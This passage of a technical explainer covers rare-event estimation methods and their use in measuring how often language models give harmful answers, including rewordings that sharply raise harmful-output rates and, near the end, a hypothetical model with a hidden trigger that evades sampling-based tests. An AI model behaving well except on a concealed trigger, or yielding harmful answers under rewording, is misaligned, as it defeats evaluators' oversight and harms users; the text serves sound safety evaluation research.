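sum of 1_A(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ) × log h_φ(xᵢ)

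over samples xᵢ from some earlier proposal. If the family consists of normals with a fixed standard deviation, the solution is just the weighted average of the samples that hit the event. For Z above 4, it is 4.23 in a large sample.

The first round is difficult because samples from the original distribution almost never hit the event. The usual solution is to begin with an easier event. The analyst fits a proposal to the highest 10% of the first samples, draws new samples from it, and repeats until the 10% cut-off passes 4. In large samples, the proposals' centres would be 1.76, 3.32 and 4.23, so three rounds are enough. The method requires a score function, which measures how close each sample is to the event. Here the score is Z itself.

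*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the method to choose proposal distributions for sampling harmful outputs from language models. It takes the first samples from a random assortment of proposals instead of raising a threshold in stages.

The result depends on the family of proposal distributions. For the two-tailed event, the best single normal with a standard deviation of 1 is centred at 0, which is the same as crude Monte Carlo. If the standard deviation can vary too, the method sets it to 4.23 and covers both tails. A mixture of two normals would do better still, but only if the early samples include points from both tails. The weighted sum has no terms for regions that those samples missed, so the method can't move the proposal towards them.

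### Heavy-tailed losses

Moving the centre of a normal distribution is a special case of exponential tilting, which multiplies a density by e^(bx) for some b > 0 and rescales it so that the total probability is 1. Tilting fails if losses follow a power law, where the probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−α) and a smaller tail index α means a heavier tail. The factor e^(bx) grows faster than any power of x shrinks, so the multiplied density has an infinite integral and cannot be rescaled to 1.

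A power law with a heavier tail can serve as the proposal instead. Suppose a loss in millions of dollars follows a power law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2, so that its chance of exceeding $1 billion is one in a million. Crude Monte Carlo needs 100 million samples to estimate that chance with a relative error of 10%. Sampling from a power law with an index of 0.14, which exceeds $1 billion 38% of the time, reduces the number to about 1,850. A proposal tail that is too heavy is safer than one that is too light, because a proposal with an index of 4 or more, or with a normal tail, would give the estimate infinite variance.

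The total of several heavy-tailed losses needs a different approach, because it usually becomes extreme through one huge loss rather than a moderate increase in all of them. Suppose an analyst wants the probability that ten independent losses with the same heavy-tailed distribution total more than $1 billion. By symmetry, this is ten times the probability that the total exceeds $1 billion and the tenth loss is the largest. The analyst can simulate the first nine losses, with sum S and maximum M, and then calculate exactly the chance that the tenth exceeds both M and $1 billion − S. Ten times this chance is an estimate of the probability. The true value is about one in 100,000, and the estimate from one simulation of the nine losses is usually within a few per cent of it. Crude Monte Carlo would need almost 10 million simulations for a 10% relative error.

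### Nested simulations

In a nested simulation, the analyst can change the sampling distribution in either loop. If v is the weight for the inputs and w the weight for the outcomes, the estimate is

average over Y of v(Y) × f(average over X of w(X|Y) × X)

Changing the distribution sampled in the outer loop helps when the danger comes from rare inputs, as in the running example, where a few values of q account for most of the expected loss. In the test case, with a threshold of 3 and 10,000 inner draws per outer draw, sampling Y from a normal centred at 3 reduces the number of outer draws from 74,000 to about 380, and the total number of inner draws from 740 million to 3.8 million. The 5% bias from the inner loop stays the same. Adaptive sampling saves fewer draws than before because more of the outer draws are now near the threshold.

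Importance sampling in the inner loop helps when the inputs are ordinary but the outcome is rare. With the regulator's limit of 1% a year, for example, plain simulation took about 10,000 simulated years per outer draw. If catastrophe occurs when a normally distributed stress passes a level set by the inputs, centring the proposal at that level reduces this to about 270 years. Doing so also reduces the bias, which is proportional to the variance of an inner draw. But a proposal that misses a route to failure makes all the inner averages too low, and averaging over the outer loop doesn't correct that.

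Some problems require two changes to the sampling distribution. Glasserman and Li (2003), in *Importance Sampling for Portfolio Credit Risk*, studied large losses on loans whose defaults depend on shared economic conditions. They raise the default probabilities under given conditions and also make bad conditions more common in the simulation. The second change matters more when defaults are strongly linked. Cyberattacks that exploit the same software flaw would have a similar structure.

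The published measurements for double-loop methods come mostly from physics. A McKean–Vlasov equation describes how one member of a large population moves when its movement depends on the distribution of the whole population. In *Double-Loop Importance Sampling for McKean-Vlasov Stochastic Differential Equation*, Ben Rached, Haji-Ali and colleagues (2022) simulated a population of oscillators in the outer loop and a single oscillator within that population in the inner loop. They pushed this oscillator towards the rare event with a force they calculated in advance from a separate equation.

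For an event with a probability of 0.025%, this reduced the squared relative error about 6,000-fold for one fixed population and about 1,000-fold for the whole estimate. To get within 5% of the true value, they needed 57 outer draws with 186 inner draws each, compared with an estimated 1,711 and 14,864 without importance sampling, so the total number of inner draws fell about 2,400-fold. For an event with a probability of 5.6%, the reduction was only 14-fold. The plain method would have taken too long to run, so they estimated how many draws it would need. The comparison does not include the work of calculating the force, which becomes much harder in problems with more dimensions.

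*Multilevel Importance Sampling for Rare Events Associated With the McKean–Vlasov Equation* (Ben Rached, Haji-Ali and colleagues, 2022), a second paper by the same team, adds multilevel simulation. This reduced the computation needed for a relative error ε from order ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³. Importance sampling helped less with the corrections between levels. It reduced their squared relative error about 100-fold for a fixed population and 10-fold overall. The team had chosen the force to suit the original quantity, not the corrections. *Multi-index importance sampling for McKean-Vlasov stochastic differential equations* (2023) reduces the order of computation further, to ε⁻² (log ε)², for smooth quantities.

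In all three papers, the last step is a plain average over both loops. Applying a threshold to the inner average would introduce a step function, which adds bias and produces corrections of zero, so an analyst can't assume the same savings in that case.

### Simpler ways to reduce variance

Lecture slides by Uribe distinguish importance sampling from methods that place samples more cleverly and methods that use what the analyst already knows. Neither of these other kinds can fail as badly as importance sampling, and both combine well with it.

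Conditional Monte Carlo replaces the last random step with an exact calculation, as in preintegration and the example of the ten losses. It suits risk models that have a formula for that step.

Stratification divides the range of an input into bands of known probability and takes a set number of samples from each. It suits risk models that depend mainly on one or two inputs. In the running example, 1,000 ordinary samples would include about 23 values of q above 0.1. The analyst could instead take 500 samples from that band and 500 from the rest, then weight the two averages by 2.3% and 97.7%. For a given total number of samples, the estimate is most precise when the number in each band is proportional to the band's probability times the standard deviation of the model's output within it.

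Control variates use a related quantity with a known average. For example, a simplified risk model may have a formula for its expected loss when the full model doesn't. The analyst runs both models on the same random draws and uses the known error in the simplified result to correct the full one. If the two results have correlation ρ, the best correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance about fivefold. The method suits expected losses better than rare-event probabilities, because a rare event is often only weakly correlated with the control. Using Z itself as the control for the event that Z exceeds 4 gives a correlation of only 0.024, which reduces the variance by less than 0.1%.

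## Splitting a rare event into less rare steps

To choose a proposal for importance sampling, the analyst needs to know roughly which samples lead to the rare event. Splitting keeps the original distribution and approaches the event in stages. At each stage, the program keeps the samples that have come closest to the event, copies them and lets the copies vary. It can then estimate a probability of one in a million by multiplying the probabilities of six successive steps, each one in ten.

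The idea dates from the 1950s, when physicists used it to study particles and polymers. Engineers call the modern version subset simulation, and mathematicians and chemists usually call it adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as one method. The method is unrelated to multilevel Monte Carlo, despite the similar name.

### The algorithm

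Suppose F is the rare event and F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly rare events, each contained in the one before, with F_m = F. Then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(F_m|F_(m−1))

For example, the probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but each head has a probability of one half given the heads before it. In a risk model the steps are less obvious, so the analyst needs a score function, as in the cross-entropy method. The simulated loss is a natural choice. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, describes a version that finds the intermediate thresholds as it runs:

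1. Draw n sets of inputs from the risk model and calculate their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of the samples exceed.
3. Discard the other samples and copy the survivors until there are n samples again.
4. Make a random change to the inputs of each copy. Accept or reject the change by a rule that preserves the original distribution, and reject any change that takes the score below the threshold.
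5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least 10% of the samples are in the rare event. After L thresholds, the estimate is 0.1^L times the share of samples in the event.

Without step 4, no copy could score higher than the best of the original n samples. The moves form a Markov chain, in which each new sample depends only on the previous one. In Zuev's version, the program changes each input separately. It always accepts a change to a more likely value, and accepts a change to a less likely one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities. It then checks the score.

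If the risk model simulates an attack over time, the program can instead copy an attack up to the moment it first passed the threshold and simulate the rest afresh.

### A one-in-a-million example

Suppose the true probability is one in a million, and the program uses six stages, each with a conditional probability of 0.1 and 1,000 samples. If the samples were independent, the relative variance of each stage's estimate would be (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add if they are small, so the total is 0.054 and the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million samples for the same accuracy. Splitting needs about 5,500 runs of the risk model, because 100 of the samples at each later stage are survivors whose scores the program has already computed.

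Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 5,400 samples per stage, or about 32,000 in total. With a conditional probability of 0.5, the 20 stages would take about 40,000 in total. With 0.01, the total would be about 89,000 because each stage would be harder to estimate. Zuev reports that 0.1 is close to the best choice. For a given accuracy, the total grows with the square of the number of stages, so estimating a one-in-a-trillion probability takes only four times as many samples as estimating a one-in-a-million probability.

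Zuev tested the algorithm on an event with a probability of one in 10 billion. A single run with 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 in 10 billion. That is 58% too high, but crude Monte Carlo with 9,100 samples would almost certainly have given zero.

The 23% figure underestimates the relative error because the samples aren't independent. Copies of the same survivor start out identical, and a few moves may not separate them much. *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (2022) accounts for this by multiplying a stage's relative variance by 1 + φ, where φ measures the correlation between samples. If φ were 2 at all five later stages, the relative error in the example would rise to 38%. Correlation between stages can increase the error further.

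More moves between stages reduce the correlation, but each move that changes the inputs requires another run of the risk model, even if the program rejects the move. Large changes usually take the score below the threshold, and small ones produce near-copies of the previous inputs. Zuev recommends adjusting the size of the changes so that the program accepts 30% to 50% of them.

### When the estimate is unbiased

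If the analyst fixes the thresholds in advance and the moves preserve the right distribution, the estimate is unbiased. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) uses fixed thresholds. Badly chosen thresholds may produce stages that are nearly impossible or nearly certain to pass. Setting each threshold from the samples avoids this problem, but in subset simulation it generally introduces a small bias. As the number of samples n grows, the bias shrinks as 1/n, faster than the estimate's scatter, which shrinks as 1/√n.

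For attacks or other processes that unfold over time, adaptive thresholds need not cause bias. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that a correctly written program gives unbiased estimates for any score function and any number of samples.

However, the program must remove every simulated path at or below the threshold, even when several are tied. In one test, where several paths could have the same highest score, a version that always removed exactly one path gave an average estimate of 1.4 in a trillion. The true probability was 120 in a trillion. Ties would be common in a risk model that scores an attack by the number of steps it has completed.

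### When the score misses a route

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in nearly every run. Suppose most simulated attacks do steadily growing damage, and one attack in 10 million becomes a catastrophe this way. One attack in 1,000 is instead a sleeper, which does no damage until the end, when it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Sleepers therefore add one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, bringing the true total to 1.1 in a million.

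The analyst scores each attack by the damage it has done so far and uses 1,000 attacks per stage. The first stage contains about one sleeper, which usually does no damage, so the program discards it. The remaining stages follow the other attacks and give an estimate of about one in 10 million, which is 11 times too low.

In about one run in 1,000, a sleeper in the first stage causes a catastrophe, gets the highest score and survives every selection. After two rounds of copying, a tenth of the samples are catastrophes descended from that one attack. The program then stops and reports a probability of 0.001, about 900 times too high. The average estimate over all runs is 1.1 in a million, as expected in theory, but an analyst who makes 20 runs has a 98% chance of seeing only estimates that are far too low.

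Bréhier and colleagues measured the same effect in a simulated particle that could move between two wells through an upper or a lower channel. They estimated the probability that it would reach the far well before falling back, first using its distance from the start as the score. Two million runs with 100 paths each gave a probability of 1.7 in a billion, and paths through the upper channel accounted for about 70% of it.

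They then used the particle's horizontal position as the score. In 98% of the runs that gave a nonzero estimate, every successful path took the lower channel, and the average estimate was 0.55 in a billion. In 0.08% of them, every successful path took the upper channel, and the average estimate was 2,300 in a billion. Those runs contributed about three-quarters of the overall average. Even after two million runs, the 95% confidence interval for the upper channel's contribution was 1.9 ± 1.75 in a billion.

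The best possible score is the committor, the probability of reaching the event from the current state. In the attack example, it would give a sleeper a score of one in 1,000 from the start, far above that of an ordinary attack, so the program would keep it. Nobody knows the committor in advance, because its value at the start is the probability the analyst is trying to estimate. But even a rough approximation can help. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimates the committor from simulated data. Parulekar and Liu (2026) adapt splitting to language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, as do Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *SCARCE*, which uses a learned score.

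### Checking a result

Repeating the whole calculation with new random numbers, as with sample recycling, gives a standard error that accounts for the correlation between samples. The analyst should plot the repeated estimates on a logarithmic scale. A cluster of low values and one value a thousand times higher suggest that a route to the event was poorly sampled. As with importance sampling, the analyst shouldn't discard the high value as an outlier.

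The final answer should be the average of the estimates, not of their logarithms. The estimates are skewed even when the score is the committor. If the program replaces one sample at a time and uses only 10 samples, a typical run for a one-in-a-million event gives about half the true probability, and occasional high estimates bring the average up to the true value.

The program should also record which original sample each final sample descends from. In one of Bréhier and colleagues' runs, all 20 final paths came from only two of the original 20. The same can happen with 1,000 samples, which may then contain little more information than a handful. Botev and L'Ecuyer (2019), in *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting*, instead start each run from a single sample, so different runs share no ancestors. They show that how much the number of final samples varies between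 runs indicates how well those samples represent the rare event.

If every run discards the sleepers, none of these checks is likely to reveal them, but a second score function might. In the attack example, a score that also counted the access an attacker had gained could keep the sleepers and give an estimate about ten times higher. Since both scores should give the same average, the disagreement would show that at least one set of runs was too small. Bréhier and colleagues recommend adding runs until the confidence intervals from different scores overlap, though six million runs were not enough in their hardest version of the two-channel problem.

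If all the scores favour the same route, their estimates can agree and still be wrong. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) objects that subset simulation extrapolates from its first samples, and argues that users need better ways to check the assumptions behind this extrapolation.

### Splitting or importance sampling

Importance sampling is usually more efficient than splitting when the analyst knows where the event lies. To estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4 with a relative error of 10%, importance sampling with the proposal centred at 4 needed about 450 samples. Splitting would need roughly 18,000, even if the samples were independent.

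Splitting requires less knowledge of this kind. In the two-tailed example, where the proposal centred at 4 missed the lower tail, splitting can use the distance from zero as the score and produces samples in both tails from the first stage. It also works with many inputs. Zuev got accurate estimates for a problem with 1,000 inputs, using 3,000 samples per stage.

Importance sampling also requires densities to compute its weights, while splitting over time needs only a simulator that can restart from a saved state. Splitting therefore suits a complicated program whose probabilities have no formula. But it helps little when an event has no near misses, because if the only possible scores are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", there are no intermediate stages.

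Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, show that with many samples, even a very bad score gives splitting at most about twice the variance of crude Monte Carlo with the same number of starting samples. Importance sampling has no such limit, because a bad proposal can make its variance infinite. For rare events, however, the limit on splitting is too loose to help much. With a one-in-a-million probability and 1,000 starting samples, it still allows a relative error of about 4,500%.

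*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the methods by using the stages of subset simulation to build importance-sampling proposals for events with several separate failure regions.

### When the score is noisy

In a nested simulation, the score may be an average of random inner draws, which makes it noisy. Whether the noise matters depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. To estimate the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold, the program can treat the inner draws as extra inputs and use splitting as before.

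If the target is the probability that the *expected* loss exceeds a threshold, the noise generally biases the estimate upward, as in plain two-loop simulation. Subset simulation and importance sampling don't remove this bias, because they converge to the same wrong answer as crude Monte Carlo (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024, *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning*).

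In the test case, with a threshold of 4.75, the true probability is one in a million. With 100 inner draws per score, the splitting estimate would converge to about 390 in a million. Splitting would select samples partly because their inner draws happened to be high, so the true inner averages of the final samples would have a mean of only about 2.6, far below the threshold.

Each score still needs 24,000 inner draws to keep the bias near 5%. If the samples were independent, 32,000 scores would be enough for a 10% sampling error. That would take about 780 million inner draws in total, compared with 2.4 trillion for plain two-loop simulation.

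Pires and colleagues remove the noise by fitting a surrogate to the noisy scores with Gaussian process regression, which also estimates its own uncertainty. They then run subset simulation on the surrogate. For each new run of the original model, their program chooses the inputs that should most reduce the chance of putting a sample on the wrong side of the threshold. On a standard test with two inputs, four failure regions and a failure probability of 0.45%, about 200 runs were enough. But they assumed that the noise was normally distributed and the same size everywhere. If the model's output is only whether a catastrophe happens, the size of the noise depends on the catastrophe's probability, so the method would need adapting.

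*MCMC design-based non-parametric regression for rare-event. Application to nested risk computations* (Fort, Gobet and Moulines, 2016) combines Markov-chain moves with regression. The rare event, such as there being more than 100 ransomware gangs, depends only on the outer inputs, so the program can check without noise whether a sample belongs to it. The chain stays inside that event, and the program makes one inner draw at each step and fits a curve to the results. This concentrates the regression on dangerous inputs.

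The method gives averages conditional on the rare event, so the analyst must estimate the event's probability separately. Fort and colleagues' bound on the final error also requires a function f with a limited slope, so the bound covers the average amount by which the expected loss exceeds $1 billion, but not the probability that it does.

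## Measuring rare behaviour of AI models

One input to an AI risk model may be the rate at which an AI model does something harmful, such as helping with a crime or deleting a user's data. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion conversations a day would have about a thousand failures a day. Since 2024, researchers have adapted importance sampling and splitting to measure such rates.

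### Prompts in the outer loop, answers in the inner loop

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Prompts vary too, so measuring the behaviour involves sampling prompts and then sampling answers to each one.

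The overall rate of harmful answers is the average elicitation probability. By the tower property, one answer per prompt is enough to estimate it. The share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold t is a nested expectation:

E[H(P(harmful answer | c) − t)]

where H is the step function from the earlier examples.

Suppose every prompt to model A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer (its elicitation probability). With model B, 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 10% chance, and the others have none. Both models have an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. But someone who finds one of model B's bad prompts and tries it ten times has a 65% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 0.1% for ten tries of any prompt to model A.

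A tester who samples one answer per prompt can't tell the two models apart. With 100 answers per prompt, the tester could count the prompts that produce more than one harmful answer. This would be about 0.1% of prompts for model B and 0.005% for model A. The true shares of prompts with an elicitation probability above 1% are 0.1% for model B and zero for model A.

Most studies simplify the problem by dealing with one layer at a time. Some hold the prompt fixed and vary the answer. Others make the model always choose the most likely next token, so each prompt has only one answer and an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1.

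### Rare prompts

Wu and Hilton took the second approach in a 2025 ICLR paper. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and generated random prompts in eight ways, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token next.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods for estimating how likely a model is to produce a particular token on a random prompt. To check the estimates, the researchers measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, usually 256 for each model and kind of prompt. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 prompts, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

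Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one samples tokens more often if they tend to make the target more likely, treating each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. One fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activations just before the output into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can combine the first part from one prompt with the second part from another, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

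The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors. A typical error of 5 means the estimate was about five times too high or too low.

| Method | Typical error, one-layer model | Typical error, four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 4 | 7 |
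| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but its errors were still large. They would be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, and a tester facing a real rare event wouldn't have those answers. More samples improved quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. The method treats two parts of the activations as independent when they aren't, which causes a bias that more samples can't remove.

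Parulekar and Liu returned to the same models and tokens in July 2026 with two changes. The first was a new way of scoring estimates. Wu and Hilton's main score, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

(true value / estimate) − ln(true value / estimate) − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low costs 6.7, one that is ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero has no finite cost. This is a problem because importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. It was also why Wu and Hilton needed a fitted formula. Parulekar and Liu's replacement, for a true probability p and an estimate p̂, is

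loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimation. At α = 1.5, estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same loss. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more heavily, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Each loss is multiplied by p^(α−2) before averaging over tokens, so that the rarest tokens count about as much as the others.

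Their second change was to apply splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that random prompts produce, then moved samples through it in stages. The score was how far the target token was ahead of or behind the strongest other token. Activations are continuous, so the program can change them slightly, whereas changing even one token of a prompt may alter the output greatly.

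The best method depends on α. At α = 1.5, splitting beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting, because it tends to overestimate and the score penalizes overestimates less at that value.

Quadratic logit decomposition overestimates most for the rarest events. The size of this bias is unknown, which makes it a poor safety margin, even though someone deciding whether to release an AI model may prefer an overestimate. Starting from a less biased estimate and adding an explicit margin would be clearer. Parulekar and Liu's method would need a wide margin because its errors vary more from token to token. The fitted distribution may also be wrong in the tail, and some activations the program reaches may not correspond to any possible prompt.

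The reference values are also uncertain. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four cases, so the reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues studied the inner layer in a paper for the 2026 ICML conference. They gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they first took the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random answers. A separate AI model, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

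| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. With few tries per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 tries per request it gave harmful answers to more.

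The last column only approximates the share of requests above a fixed elicitation probability. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly produce a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. At 1 in 10,000 the chance is 63%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 10%. Finding the share above a particular threshold requires estimating each request's elicitation probability.

To get those estimates with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled answers from an altered version of the AI model that is more likely to produce harmful ones, then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. The altered model must stay close to the original, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token in a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times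 as likely.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it did not test the method on much rarer events. Some estimates are far below the tested range, including one of 5 in a trillion, and no count of harmful answers confirms them.

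Angell and colleagues also had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, the estimated elicitation probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. Nobody has checked the low figure, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful answers quickly. A tester who measures the inner layer precisely for one wording may therefore learn little about how the model responds when other users word the same request differently.

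They then treated all 7,725 rewordings as the outer loop, which gave the distribution of elicitation probabilities across prompts. They extrapolated from this distribution to forecast the worst case among larger numbers of prompts.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Their proposal is also a version of the model that is more likely to produce the event. Angell and colleagues need examples of the event to choose their proposal, which can be hard to find if the event is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead use a separate signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal might be the probability of a delete command.

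The tests covered more than 300 events on two language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The events had independently calculated probabilities as low as one in a billion. One family of events depended on whether certain tokens appeared in the answer. For events in this family with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the work of building the proposal.

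The individual estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for those events were within about a factor of 16 of the true value, which is close enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. Yang and colleagues also warn that the signal may favour only some of the ways an event can happen, and that this can't be detected from the weights.

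### Copying promising answers

A program can also keep the original model and apply splitting at intervals while the model writes an answer. Deciding which unfinished answers are promising enough to copy is difficult. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses learned "twist functions" to summarise what an unfinished answer implies about its ending.

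Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this training in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their program gives every unfinished answer a weight and groups similar answers. It then keeps about the same number of copies of answers in each group, even a very unlikely one, and divides the group's total weight among them. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that show the behaviour. It is unbiased however the program forms the groups, although bad groups make it very noisy. The program groups answers by the model's activations early in an answer, and later by a score for the behaviour itself.

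In their main test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and they estimated how often the continuation was toxic. For one opening, about a million plain samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Plain sampling needed 2.16 times as many samples as the best version of the method to reach the same accuracy. Grouping by the score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling.

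The average of 40 runs was within 4% of the reference value, but this overstates the method's accuracy. A single run of 14,336 samples had a typical relative error of about 160%, so the average of 40 runs still had a typical error of about 25%. The reference value is also based on only 13 toxic stories. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's estimates were within 14% to 26% of the reference, but the behaviours were much more common, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%.

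The method of Liu and colleagues has its clearest advantage when someone changes the definition of harm after the test. They lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event more than six times as common, and recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The better versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. The method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal distribution was concentrated on the original event.

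### Tests without access to the weights

Most of these methods need the AI model's weights or activations, which companies rarely share with outside testers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and answers. RARETRAP creates each prompt by converting 200 random numbers into 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second language model. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts, so subset simulation can move in stages towards prompts that produce more extreme answers.

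The study measured two behaviours that have natural scores, extremely long answers and endless repetition. It estimated the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens as 1.3% for GPT-5.4, using 1,900 prompts, and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 3,700. The average estimates agreed with plain sampling in all four settings where the two were compared. The study doesn't claim accuracy for much rarer events. Its program also ignores ties, which can bias splitting, and many long answers tie because they stop at the same length limit.

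SCARCE, by Wang and colleagues, is for behaviours without a natural score. It learns a score from labelled examples by measuring how close a new case is to known failures. In a test on images of handwritten digits, where the true error rate was about 0.4%, its estimates had an average error 400 to 500 times smaller than those of standard subset simulation. But at a rate of 0.4%, plain sampling needs only about 25,000 samples for a relative error of 10%, so this test doesn't show how the method performs on very rare events.

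Wang and colleagues also estimated how often attackers would get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied the measured success rate of automated attacks, between 5% and 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. The estimates were on average within 2.6% of reference values that were uncertain by about 28%. The event is rare mainly because of the assumed share, so a tenfold error in that share would cause a tenfold error in the estimate.

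| Study | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Weights | About one in a billion, on tiny models | Error factor of 5 instead of 14, four-layer model |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | About one in a billion, on tiny models | Depends on the penalty for underestimation |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
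| Yang and colleagues | Weights | One in a billion, on small models | Over 800 times, for one family of events |
| Liu and colleagues | Activations | About 1 in 80,000, on a tiny model | 2.16 times fewer samples at best |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Above 1 in 10,000 | Up to 3,700 prompts per estimate |
| Wang and colleagues | Labelled failures and a judge's activations | About 1 in 250, on images | Error 400 to 500 times smaller than standard subset simulation |

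Researchers have tested these methods at rates of one in a billion only on small models and on events that a program can define exactly, such as the appearance of a token. For harmful answers from models that people might use, the tests go down to only around 1 in 10,000. Using these methods to supply a risk model with a one-in-a-billion rate for a current AI model would therefore mean applying them well outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

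### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, is trying to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without finding a single example of it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function whose output is a string of 256 bits. Importance sampling fails here because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability that a random input gives that output is still easy to estimate. It is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because the function behaves as if its output were random.

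An AI model could in principle have a similar trigger, behaving well except when a prompt contains a signal that the model can detect but a tester can't produce. Every sampling method would then give an estimate of zero for the probability of bad behaviour. Someone who could work out from the weights how the trigger operates might still be able to estimate how often it would activate.

This kind of reasoning starts from a presumption of independence. The analyst treats two quantities as independent if there is no known reason for them to be related, and revises the estimate if a relationship is found. For example, if a failure needs two internal conditions that each occur once in 100,000 prompts, the first estimate is one in 10 billion, which the analyst can calculate without seeing both conditions occur together. If the same feature of a prompt triggers both conditions, the true probability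 could be as high as one in 100,000.

A second benefit Wu and Hilton see is that developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of misbehaving. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that make the model misbehave and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate that doesn't depend on finding such prompts could reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

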